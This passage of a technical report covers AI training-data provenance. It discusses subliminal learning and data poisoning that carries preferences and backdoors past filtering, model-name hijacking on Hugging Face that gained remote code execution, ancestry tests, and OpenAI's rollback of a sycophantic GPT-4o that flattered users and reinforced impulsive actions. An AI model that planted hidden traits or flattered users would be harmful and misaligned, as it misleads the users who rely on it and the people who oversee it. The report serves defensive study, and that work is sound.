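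Later work suggests that preferences can pass between models without a shared starting point, which makes that condition less reassuring. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the experiment with many pairs of small models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group. Their median gain was 35 percentage points in the probability of naming the chosen animal. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, 19% of the students passed the same test, and the median gain among them was 0.8 percentage points. A shared starting point therefore made transfer much stronger in these tests. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports no advantage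 from a shared starting point in any of eight comparisons, so the importance of sharing one seems to depend on the set-up.

Researchers have also studied what in the numbers carries the preference. Tang and colleagues generated lists of random numbers with the same frequencies as in the teacher's output. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in one family of models, but only 5% to 36% in another. *A balloon effect* (2026) found that evening out one visible pattern in the numbers, as a defender might try to do, led to no detectable reduction in what the student learned.

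A preference for owls is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that other researchers have passed on backdoors in the same way. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) also used more realistic data than lists of numbers. Its teacher model favoured a particular person, country or religion while writing short answers to everyday questions. The researchers then told another language model exactly how the attack worked and asked it to remove the suspicious answers, but it caught less than 6% of them.

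Paraphrasing every answer helped more, but not enough. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, one of the student models trained on answers from a teacher model that favoured Ronald Reagan, still named him in response to 60% of test questions about its favourites, compared with 80% without a serious defence.

For this attack, the share of poisoned data mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. A set of 5,000 answers with 2,000 poisoned worked as well as a set of 10,000 with 4,000 poisoned, and most of the experiments used only poisoned data. The method would therefore be of little use to someone who plants a few comments on the web, but it could be much more useful to a supplier who sells a whole dataset.

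Suppose the phishing-filter company buys 20,000 example e-mails that a supplier generated with another model. Its staff could read all of them and find nothing wrong. A record of which model wrote the e-mails would not reveal a hidden trait either, but if someone later found a problem in that model, the company would know from the record that its own product might be affected. It could not learn this by filtering the e-mails' content.

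### Harm without an attacker

Data of unknown origin can do harm even when nobody has tampered with it. LAION-5B, a list of about five billion captioned images collected automatically from the web, was one of the main sources of training data for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B.

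That is about one image in five million, so a person who checked a random sample of several thousand would almost certainly have found none. Even a fault this rare matters here because each image is a record of a crime against a child, and anyone who downloaded the full dataset could have received copies without knowing it.

By that time many developers had built other image generators on models trained with the dataset. Cesarano and Monperrus write that nobody could list them all. Deleting an entry from a list of links doesn't change the copies that people have already downloaded or the models they have already trained.

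### Has anyone poisoned a model outside a laboratory?

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used their first attack by searching for domains that had changed hands after a dataset's release and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images for which they had the originals, they found one such domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements in place of the pictures. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand of the domains whose images had changed and found nothing that looked malicious.

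This search covered one kind of attack on two image datasets and ended in 2022. It provides little evidence about text and none about false edits or comments that were in place before anyone collected the data. The later experiments don't provide the missing evidence, because the researchers poisoned their own models and only estimated how well an attacker would do on the open web.

A successful attack might go unnoticed because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until somebody uses the trigger, and few outsiders can search the training data of a commercial model. The necessary skills are also common. Criminals already buy expired domains to exploit the trust that people still place in them, and vandals edit Wikipedia every day.

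However, the known attacks on AI developers' supply chains have mostly involved code, perhaps because it is easier to use than poisoned training data. The malicious models on Hugging Face contained ordinary harmful code. So did a poisoned release of LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to language models, which stole passwords and keys from its users in early 2026. Both attacks took effect as soon as someone loaded or installed the files. An attacker who poisons web text may have to wait months for a developer to collect it and train on it, and the attack may still fail.

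Propaganda is a more likely motive for poisoning text, since someone who wants to spread a claim has reason to post it widely anyway. But a chatbot that repeats a propaganda site's claim may not have learned it from that site in training. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so it may have just found the page. It may also have learned the claim from a newspaper that reported it. To show that the site poisoned the model, an investigator would have to switch off web search, find the site's text in the training data and, ideally, compare the model with one trained without that text. Usually only the developer could do this, and only if it had kept a record of its training data.

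## How can the origin of training data be recorded and checked?

A developer can record where training data came from in anything from a paragraph of prose to a signed list of hashes. Prose can describe things a hash can't capture, such as how the collectors chose their examples, but readers have to trust the developer's account. With hashes and signatures, readers can check claims themselves, but the range of claims they can check is narrower.

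Suppose the 20,000 example e-mails that the phishing company buys from a supplier arrive in four files of 5,000 e-mails each. Engineers call such pieces of a larger dataset shards.

### Written descriptions

Gebru and colleagues proposed a well-known format, the datasheet, in *Datasheets for Datasets*. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) summarises it as a document in which a dataset's creators explain why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what people should use it for, and who will distribute and maintain it. From a good datasheet for the e-mails, the phishing company would learn which inboxes they came from, whether another model wrote any of them, and what instructions the labellers had.

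People have to read datasheets one at a time, which doesn't suit a developer who trains on hundreds of datasets. Mahari and colleagues suggest an alternative, the Data Provenance Card, which is closer to a bibliography. A program fills it in from a database of sources, creators, licences and languages, and a developer who merges two datasets can join their cards. Croissant, a format from the consortium MLCommons, and the provenance standards of the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, also put facts about a dataset into fixed fields.

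With fields like these, the phishing company could use a script to reject any dataset with no licence listed, but the script would not detect false entries.

### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials links descriptions of data to the products that depend on it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA took the view in 2023 that software bills of materials should cover AI models and their dependencies, including data. Two formats for these bills, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have extensions for this purpose. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes AI profiles for SPDX, which represent datasets, models and the relationships between them, and a CycloneDX extension that treats models as components with their own provenance and licence obligations.

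A format only provides the fields, so somebody still has to decide which ones a producer should fill in. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the member countries' cybersecurity agencies, lists ten items for each dataset:

- its name, description, content and identifier
- a hash
- its provenance, meaning who created it, where the data came from, and how people collected, cleaned and labelled it (or generated it, if it is synthetic)
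- its statistical properties and how sensitive the data is
- its licence
- its dependencies, meaning the software that people used to make it and any earlier dataset it derives from

The producer of a model should also name any earlier model that the new one is derived from. These links matter most after someone discovers a problem. When people learned of the problem in LAION-5B, for instance, nobody could list all the models that depended on the dataset. If every developer had published a bill of materials, anyone could have compiled much of that list by searching those documents.

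However, the G7 list is voluntary, and the working group warns that a bill of materials is not sufficient by itself. Users need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. The list is also vague about how to identify data. It includes an entry for the algorithm used to produce a model's hash, but none for a dataset's hash. Its only example of a dataset hash is one computed over "the dataset file", although large datasets seldom come as one file.

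### One hash for a whole dataset

The phishing company could hash each of its four shards and keep the list. For a dataset with billions of items, a list of hashes becomes unwieldy. A Merkle tree condenses the list into one hash and still lets anyone with a single item check that it belongs to the dataset.

The shards are D1 to D4, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The company hashes each shard, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the last two steps until one hash, the root, remains. Suppose someone then changes one label in D3 from 3 to 0.

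| Hash | How to compute it | After the change to D3 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | H(D1) | Same |
| h2 | H(D2) | Same |
| h3 | H(D3) | Different |
| h4 | H(D4) | Same |
| h12 | H(h1 followed by h2) | Same |
| h34 | H(h3 followed by h4) | Different |
| Root | H(h12 followed by h34) | Different |

The company can find the altered shard by following the mismatches down from the root. The roots differ, h12 matches and h34 doesn't, and of the two hashes below h34 only h3 has changed.

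Publishing the root commits the company to the whole dataset. To replace D3 with different data and keep the same root, it would need to find two different inputs with the same hash somewhere in the tree, which is impractical. The root also depends on the order of the shards, because h1 followed by h2 is a different input from h2 followed by h1.

Now suppose an auditor has D3 and the published root. The company sends her h4 and h12. She hashes D3, combines the result with h4, combines that with h12, and checks that she gets the root. She never sees the other three shards, which may contain private e-mails. Each doubling of the dataset adds only one hash to this proof, so for n items it needs

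⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 5 billion items, about as many as LAION-5B lists, that makes 33 hashes of 32 bytes each, or roughly a kilobyte. A plain list of all the hashes would take up 5 billion × 32 bytes = 160 gigabytes.

### Signed manifests

A hash is more useful when readers know who vouches for it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching signed records, called manifests, to photographs, videos and other media. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the standard to datasets and models. Most training datasets are in text or binary formats that can't hold a manifest inside the file, as a photograph can, so the manifest goes in a separate file that gives the data's location and hash.

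Manifests can refer to one another through what C2PA calls ingredients. A fine-tuned model has two, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. The phishing company's manifest would point to the e-mails and to the general language model. If that model's developer had published a manifest, it would in turn point to the model's training data. A dataset can also have separate manifests for its training, test and evaluation parts. If these include a hash for every e-mail, an outsider can check whether any test e-mail also appears in the training part, but this finds only exact copies.

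C2PA represents a collection of files as a plain list of their addresses and hashes, an approach it considers simple and efficient. A developer with billions of items might prefer to sign a Merkle root instead.

C2PA points out that SPDX 2.3 files have no signature, so an attacker who alters a component can also change its recorded hash to match. With a signed manifest, the attacker would also need the signer's private key. But a supplier can sign a false account of where its e-mails came from, and even a truthful manifest doesn't prove that a particular model trained on the data it lists. A later section covers that proof.

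### Where the chain breaks

Hashes suit data that stays the same, but preparing training data mostly means changing it. For example, a crawler saves a web page, and the developer records the address, the date and a hash. Another program then strips out the menus and advertisements. The remaining text has a different hash, and nobody can tell from the two hashes that one file came from the other.

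Next, the developer filters the collection. The original root still covers every page the crawler saved, including those the filter rejected, so it no longer describes the training data. To check the filtering, an outsider would need the original pages, the exact version of the filter and its settings. Some filters are themselves trained models, so the origin of their training data also needs to be recorded and checked.

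Deduplication can lose the text's origin in a different way. If a dozen other sites have copied the bank's advice, the developer may keep one copy and delete the rest. The remaining copy could come from a site that took the text without permission, and the record would then name that site instead of the bank.

Next, the developer converts the text to numbered tokens. Many training programs join the documents end to end and cut the joined text into equal lengths, so one training example may contain the end of the bank's advice and the start of a recipe. Finally, the developer mixes sources in chosen proportions, repeating some and using only part of others. A list of the sources doesn't show whether the model trained on the bank's page once, five times or never.

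A developer can keep the chain intact through all these steps by recording the root of the input, the program and settings used, and the root of the output at each one. Anyone with access to the input could then repeat a step and compare the roots, provided that the program gives the same result every time.

Synthetic data is harder to trace because its source is a model with training data of its own. In the collections that Mahari and colleagues studied, 45.5% of the datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use contained synthetic text, compared with about 13% of the others. Many came from OpenAI's models, whose terms forbid customers to use the output to develop competing models. If the record names the model, a buyer knows to check those terms, but still can't see what data the model was trained on.

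### How complete are existing records?

People also lose provenance information when they repackage datasets without the original licence terms. To measure the problem, Mahari and colleagues assembled lawyers and machine-learning researchers to audit 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, containing 1,858 datasets. They compared the licence each dataset's creators had chosen with the entries on three websites. GitHub listed no licence for 72% of the datasets, Papers with Code for 70% and Hugging Face for 69%. After a manual search, the auditors still found no licence for 31%.

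They also report that the licence information was too permissive for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. They blame this on contributors who mistook the licence for a project's code for the licence for its data. But the percentages cover more than wrong labels, as the 505 datasets behind the Hugging Face figure show:

- For 217, Hugging Face had no licence, although the creators had restricted the data to non-commercial or academic use.
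- For 164, it had a licence that allowed commercial use, but the auditors could find no licence from the creators.
- For 124, it had a licence that was looser than the real one.

The 124 wrong labels amount to 7% of all the datasets, or 22% of those for which Hugging Face listed any licence. A company that relied on one of these labels could break the creators' terms without knowing it.

Licences are only one part of provenance, and probably the easiest to audit. Volunteers had to read about 500 academic papers to find out where the text itself came from. Mahari and colleagues write that original sources are often lost or little known after several rounds of repackaging.

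Later counts show no clear improvement. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) reports that 72% of datasets on Hugging Face had no licence. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences from datasets to the models trained on them, using records of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models. Only 20.7% of non-commercial terms carried over to the model, and only 3.9% of share-alike terms, which require people to release adaptations under the same licence. A dropped term isn't always a breach, since courts have disagreed about when training on copyrighted material is fair use. But someone who reads only the model's licence won't learn that the data came with conditions.

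Common open-source licences require people to pass on the licence text. In a 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues found that 3.5% of the 1,015 datasets labelled with such a licence included the full text.

To build their sample, the researchers started with 152,246 models on Hugging Face, almost all of which had at least one "like" from a user. They searched each model's page, and the pages of any models it derived from, for the name of a training dataset. They could link 39,942 of the models, or 26%, to an identifiable dataset. For the rest, they found no name that they could trace to a dataset, though a name is about the least that a provenance record can contain. Commercial developers may keep better records internally, but these audits can't show whether they do.

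### What do security agencies recommend?

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists ten practices, mainly for organisations that use AI in their work. Seven are mostly ordinary security, such as encrypting data, controlling access and erasing old drives. The other three concern provenance and integrity. The first is to use reliable sources and log the data's path in a signed, append-only record. The second is to use hashes to detect changes in storage and transit. The third is for whoever revises a dataset to sign the new version.

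The agencies then give more specific advice about data from the web. The table gives a judgement of how well the main recommendations would work for text crawled from billions of pages.

| Recommendation | Feasible at web scale? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the data on arrival and sign it | Yes | Hashing is cheap, and one signature on a Merkle root covers everything |
| Log every lasting change as a new entry | Mostly | Developers can log each processing step, but keeping every old version takes a lot of storage |
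| Compare downloads with the curator's hashes | No | Nobody curated the pages, so there are no original hashes |
| Trust an item only if many sites carry it | In part | This raises an attacker's costs but discards anything that appears only once |
| Find and remove malicious material | In part | Filters catch some of it, but no method is reliable |
| Certify that the data contains nothing malicious | No | Nobody can inspect all of it |

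The agencies acknowledge many of these limits. They say web-crawled data has no original version that a curator could attach hashes to. They call filtering out malicious data a "best-effort endeavor" and can't yet prescribe precise methods for it. They think organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data should avoid it for now.

A developer who followed the advice to trust only what many sites carry would have to count the copies before deduplication, because afterwards each text appears only once. The count can still mislead, because propagandists often publish the same claim on many sites.

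Extra clean text made little difference to poisoning in experiments by Souly and colleagues. The agencies had earlier recommended adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them.

The phishing company can't inspect the training data of the general model it downloads. In such cases, the agencies suggest asking the developer to certify that the data contained no known compromised material. Developers can keep this promise because it covers only known material, but one that had never looked for poisoned data could also honestly sign it. The agencies also suggest that developers describe their filtering and provide test results, which would give the company more evidence for judging the data.

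### Tracing an answer back to the data

A developer may first notice a problem when a finished model gives a strange answer, and then want to know where the answer came from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches a model's entire training data for passages that match its answer word for word. It works with OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which makes their training data public. One of these models was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. A search takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

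Reading all that text for every answer would take far too long, so the researchers sort it in advance. The result works like a list in dictionary order, with one entry for every token in the data, and each entry is the text from that token onwards. Passages that begin with the same words are then next to each other. To find a phrase, the program can go to the middle of the list, discard the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeat. With 4.6 trillion entries, this takes about 42 steps.

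Starting at each position in the answer, the tool finds the longest run of words that also occurs in the training data. It drops runs inside longer ones and keeps those with the least common combinations of words, about 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run, then ranks all of them by relevance. For example, when OLMo wrote that Seattle's Space Needle dated from the 1962 World Fair, the tool found the same wording on web pages that the user could open and judge.

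Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer. The model may have learned about the Space Needle from many other pages, and might have written the same sentence without this one. To test for cause, a developer would have to train a second model on the same data without the page and see whether the answer changed. Researchers can use influence functions to estimate the result from gradients, but Liu and colleagues consider that this requires too much computation for trillions of tokens.

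A failed search doesn't show that the code was absent from the training data either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. If "total = price * count" becomes "amount = cost * n", each new name interrupts the match. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method on a measure of how high each ranked the true source. It did better than the other method on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable.

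A search of the training data would reveal more about some poisoning attacks than others. Hu and colleagues wrote the attacker's command into their poisoned documents, so a search for the command could find those documents. The gibberish backdoor would be harder to trace because the model produces new random text each time. For the student model that learned to prefer owls from lists of numbers, a search would be misleading because it would return unrelated pages about owls rather than the lists.

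The phishing company couldn't run any of these searches on its general model unless the developer shared the training data or ran the searches for the company.

### Can data with a perfect record still be harmful?

Suppose an attacker uses frontrunning to get a false edit into an official Wikipedia snapshot. A developer downloads the snapshot, which has a clear licence, confirms its hash, and signs a root for every processing step. The model still trains on the attacker's text, even though every entry in the record is true.

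The methods in this section can establish where data came from and whether it has changed, but not whether it is safe to learn from. The NSA and its partners quote a similar caution about C2PA's signed records for media, which give context about a file but don't show whether its content is true. Missing provenance isn't a sign of danger either, since most anonymous web pages are harmless.

The record helps the developer trace the damage only after someone has noticed the false edit by examining the text or the model's behaviour.

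## What identifies a version of a model, and how are versions tracked and withdrawn?

The log-in library's version number, 2.4.1, follows semantic versioning, a common convention for software in which the three parts are the major, minor and patch numbers. Developers raise the major number when programs that use the library may need changes, the minor number when they add features, and the patch number when they make fixes. A developer who wants more detail can compare the source code of two versions line by line.

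Comparing two versions of a model this way is not useful, because further training usually changes almost every weight by a small amount. A comparison of two versions of the phishing filter would list billions of differences, such as 0.0213 in place of 0.0211, but would not show which e-mails the filter now treats differently.

The weights are also only one of the things that determine how a model behaves for its users. The others include:

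- the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and gives each one a number
- the prompt template, the fixed markers and wording that software puts around each message
- the system prompt, standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message
- any adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts the model without altering the main file
- the numerical precision of the calculations
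- the serving software that runs the model, and its settings, such as how much randomness to allow

An operator can change any of these without touching the weights file.

### What should a version record contain?

A hash of a model's weights reliably identifies the file, but the file and the model's behaviour can change independently, as the phishing filter shows.

| Change to the filter | Hash of the weights file | Behaviour |
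|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on ten more e-mails | Different | Probably slightly different |
| Save less precise weights | Different | Usually slightly different |
| Save the same weights in another file format | Different | Same |
| Reorder the hidden units | Different | Same, apart from rounding |
| Add an adapter | Same | Different |
| Edit the system prompt | Same | Different |
| Swap the tokenizer | Same | Possibly very different |
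| Update the serving software | Same | Possibly slightly different |

Files with different hashes can hold what is in effect the same model, because a model's hidden units (the intermediate values it computes between input and output) can be stored in any order. Suppose a tiny model has two hidden units. It multiplies its input by 2 to get the first and by 5 to get the second, then outputs 3 times the first plus 1 times the second. For an input of 1, the output is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. If someone swaps the two units, the file stores 5 before 2 and 1 before 3, and the output is 1 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 11. Ten hidden units have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so there can be millions of such files for one model.

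A minimal version record needs a hash of each weight, tokenizer and adapter file, the exact prompt template and system prompt, the numerical precision, and the version and settings of the serving software. It should also identify the parent model by hash and the training code by commit. An AI bill of materials can record some of this, but suppliers issue it once per release, and system prompts change more often than that.

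Recording the model's answers to a fixed set of test inputs, with randomness turned off, would also help. If the phishing company kept the filter's scores for 500 e-mails, it could score the same e-mails again after every change and notice a mismatched tokenizer within minutes. The test would miss any change that affects only other e-mails.

### Names and version numbers on Hugging Face

Few public models have a record like this. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) studied 52,227 language models on Hugging Face, which has no official version numbers. Developers name models however they like, and a sample of 384 names contained 148 different patterns. Only 6.64% of all the models had a version in the name. Two-thirds of those used a single number, such as "v2", and the rest used something like "v1.1".

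Existing version numbers carry little information. Major releases involved an average of 31 kinds of change and minor ones 10. But when the researchers sorted the changes into nine categories, they found no significant difference between major and minor releases, and they suspect that developers often choose the numbers arbitrarily. Many developers also publish each version in a separate repository, so versions 1 and 2 have no shared history.

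About 41% of the 1.28 million file changes in these repositories were to weights files. Ajibode and colleagues calculate that version numbers reflected only 0.66% of those changes. They seem to have divided the 3,471 models with a version in their names by the 524,419 changes to weights files, which assumes that each version number corresponds to one change. A single release can involve many uploads, so the figure probably overstates the problem, but developers clearly often replace weights without changing the model's name.

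The training code and the weights can also fall out of sync, because developers tend to keep the code on GitHub and the weights on Hugging Face. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared activity on the two sites for 325 families of models. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to reach Hugging Face, and some never did. In the most common pattern, found in 39.4% of families, the two sites were rarely active at the same time, and often one was inactive while work continued on the other.

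The researchers matched the timing of changes and did not trace individual fixes, so they regard their figures as a lower limit on the mismatch. In one mismatch, the developer of an Indonesian language model updated its GitHub code several times in July and August 2020, including a change of base model, but did not update the Hugging Face page until late September, and then only with some of the changes. Ajibode and colleagues recommend that developers link each set of weights to the code commit that produced it.

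### References that can change

Each model on Hugging Face is a repository in Git, the version-control system that most programmers use for code. Its default branch, normally called "main", refers to the latest commit. If the phishing company's program requests the general model by name alone, it gets whatever "main" refers to that day. The company could test its filter on Monday and run different weights on Tuesday without changing its own code.

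A model's name can also come to refer to someone else's model. A name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, such as "AIOrg/Translator_v1". Saraf and Balassiano (2025) work at Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, they describe how they registered account names that earlier owners had deleted.

Suppose a start-up publishes the general model, sells the business and transfers the model to the buyer's account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the phishing company's program keeps working. The buyer then deletes the start-up's empty account. An attacker registers the old account name and uploads a model under the old model name, which takes priority over the redirect. The phishing company's program now downloads the attacker's files, with no interruption to make anyone suspicious.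 If the start-up had deleted its account without transferring the model, requests would have failed until the attacker uploaded a replacement, which would have given some warning.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered the name of one deleted account and uploaded a model with code that gave them remote control of the machine that loaded it. The code worked on both services, and they removed it afterwards. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to account names anyone could register.

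After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models with missing authors and stopped customers from deploying them. That September, the researchers wrote that anyone who fetched models by name alone was still at risk.

They first recommend pinning the model, which means requesting a particular commit instead of the latest one. Git derives a commit's identifier from a hash of its contents and history, so an attacker who recreated the repository could not easily supply different files under the same identifier. A pinned request would fail instead of loading the attacker's model. The original developer could still delete the commit, which is one reason Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning important models and then copying them to storage the company controls. Checking the original developer's signature on the model would also expose a swap.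 But a company that pins a model no longer receives corrections automatically and has to watch for them.

### Can anyone tell which model another came from?

When someone finds a flaw in a model, the owners of models derived from it need to know. There can be many of them, since the 52,227 models in the naming study came from only 299 base models. Developers can name the parent model in a "base_model" tag on the model's page, but they may leave the tag out or fill it in wrongly. A company that breached the parent's licence might leave it out or falsify it on purpose.

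Researchers have therefore developed tests that infer ancestry from the models themselves. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the order of a model's hidden units. Training starts from random numbers, so there is no reason to expect the fifth unit of one model to resemble the fifth unit of a separately trained model. Fine-tuning changes the units but not their order. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units appear in the same order in both models. For two unrelated models with ten units each, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 3,628,800, and real models have thousands of units.

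The researchers applied this method to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, including one where the developer had fine-tuned the child on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number originally used to train the parent. Under certain assumptions about training, they can also calculate the exact probability that two unrelated models would match so well by chance.

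Someone trying to hide a model's parent can defeat this test by shuffling the units. A second test by Zhu and colleagues realigns the units before comparing them. It also works on models with different architectures, and could show which layers of a small Llama model came from a larger one. The test gave values close to zero for every related pair they tried, and its results on 141 unrelated pairs matched what chance would produce. However, the researchers can't prove its error rate.

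Both tests need the weights, which commercial developers often keep private. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use only a model's answers. They give a suspected parent and child the same random prompts and calculate

μ = (prompts on which both models produce the same next token) ÷ (all prompts)

Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the researchers also compare the child with a group of control models. They conclude that two models are related only if the suspected parent agrees with the child significantly more often than every control does. For example, if the filter agreed with its suspected parent on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 900, the difference would be far too large to be due to chance.

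On two collections totaling more than 600 models, this test had a precision of 90–95% (5 to 10 of every 100 matches it reported were wrong) and a recall of 80–90% (it missed 10 to 20 of every 100 real children). Using more prompts found more children but also produced more false matches, because the test began to match models that had merely learned from similar data. Precision also depended on the choice of controls, and in the more varied collection it fell below 10% with only four controls picked at random.

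Nikolić and colleagues did not test models whose developers had tried to disguise them, and none of their models had more than 4 billion weights. A false match could lead a company to withdraw a sound model or accuse an innocent developer, so with these error rates the test seems better suited to choosing which models to investigate than to settling a dispute. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) also accounts for uncertainty, by returning a list of likely relatives instead of one. With two true relatives among 50 candidates, its lists averaged 2.1 models and included both relatives 96% of the time.

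How well an ancestry test works on a modified child model depends on the test and the modification. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that extensive fine-tuning weakened some comparisons of weights, but that its own method remained reliable. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), a test based on how models refuse requests worked on quantised and fine-tuned models but did worse on distilled models and on pruned models, which have had some of their weights removed.

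Distillation is a particular problem because a student model can be trained on one model's output and get its starting weights from another. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) examines a model that started from Qwen's weights and was trained on DeepSeek's answers, and its main measure correctly links the student to Qwen. Zhu and colleagues likewise count a distilled model as independent of its teacher if the two had separate starting weights. Yet the experiments on subliminal learning showed that students can pick up hidden traits from a teacher's output. An ancestry test on the weights could therefore fail to link a model to the teacher whose flaw it inherited through training data.

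### How OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users, flattering them, encouraging impulsive actions and reinforcing anger and doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account. The software developer Simon Willison, who had criticised OpenAI's first explanation as thin (Willison, 2025), likened this one to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality.

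OpenAI had already made several major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since its launch in May 2024, so the name alone did not identify a version. This update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores used to adjust the model's weights during reinforcement learning. Such ratings can favor agreeable answers because people sometimes prefer them. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

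The update went through several checks before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed datasets | Generally good, but none designed to measure sycophancy for release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI released the update because the numbers were favourable. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. The small trial was also flawed because it relied partly on the same kind of user approval that had probably caused the fault, and users who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly.

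OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version first and paying users later.

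OpenAI rolled the model back quickly because it still had the earlier version and ran the model on its own servers. It did not first have to work out which change caused the problem. To do that properly, engineers would probably have had to train more versions, each with one change left out. A developer who publishes weights for download can release a better version or take down the old one, but cannot recall copies that people already have.

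### What can replace a patch?

Returning to an earlier version doesn't help if the flaw was there from the start. Suppose the phishing company learns that the general model its filter is built on has a backdoor. Nikolić and colleagues list three responses to a flawed parent model: stop using the derived model, retrain it from a clean parent, or protect it against the flaw. To protect the filter, the company could block the backdoor's trigger phrase before it reaches the filter, but this works only if somebody knows the phrase.

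If the parent's developer publishes a corrected model, the filter doesn't inherit the correction. The company has to fine-tune the new parent on its own e-mails and evaluate the result again, which is affordable if it kept the e-mails and settings. Correcting the parent costs its developer much more, although the developer could save some of that money by resuming from a checkpoint that predates the bad data, if it kept one and knows when that data entered the run.

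Unlearning is meant to avoid this expense by changing a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. Subtracting what the bad data added to the weights fails because every later training step depended on weights that the bad data had already altered.

In the one-weight model from the first section, for example, a wrong label moved w from 0.5 to 0.3. Suppose the model then trains on another e-mail with 2 links and the correct label, 3.

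1. The gradient is 2 × 2 × (0.3 × 2 − 3) = −9.6, so with the same learning rate, 0.05, w rises from 0.3 to 0.78.
2. Undoing the effect of the wrong label adds back 0.2, which gives 0.98.
3. Training on the correct label alone would have given 0.9.

The second training step was larger than it should have been because it was partly correcting the first. In a model with billions of weights and many thousands of steps, nobody can separate these effects exactly without repeating the training from the point where the bad data entered. Practical unlearning methods therefore usually approximate this, often by training the model further so that it stops producing the unwanted behaviour.

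It is hard to tell whether such an approximation has worked. The ideal comparison is a model trained without the bad data, but a developer who could train that model wouldn't need unlearning. The developer can instead test for the behaviour, but this can miss a backdoor whose trigger the tester doesn't know. In the poisoning experiments, fine-tuning on clean data removed only some kinds of poison. Unlearning also depends on the same provenance records as other repairs, because a developer must identify the bad data before removing its influence.

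### Do warnings about flawed models reach their users?

Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software can usually register it in a public catalogue such as CVE, which numbers the flaw and lists the affected versions. For models, the security company Protect AI runs Insights DB, a database of scan results that Hugging Face connects to its model pages. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, found 16,977 flagged models there in January 2026.

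The database covers three kinds of threat: code that runs when someone loads the file, hidden changes to the architecture that respond to a trigger, and unsafe operations that run while the model is in use. A scanner can look for all three in a model's code or structure. The database does not cover a backdoor that exists only in the weights, or a fault such as GPT-4o's sycophancy.

Nguyen and colleagues searched for the flagged models in four places. The last row of the table refers to Spaces, web applications that people host on Hugging Face.

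| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
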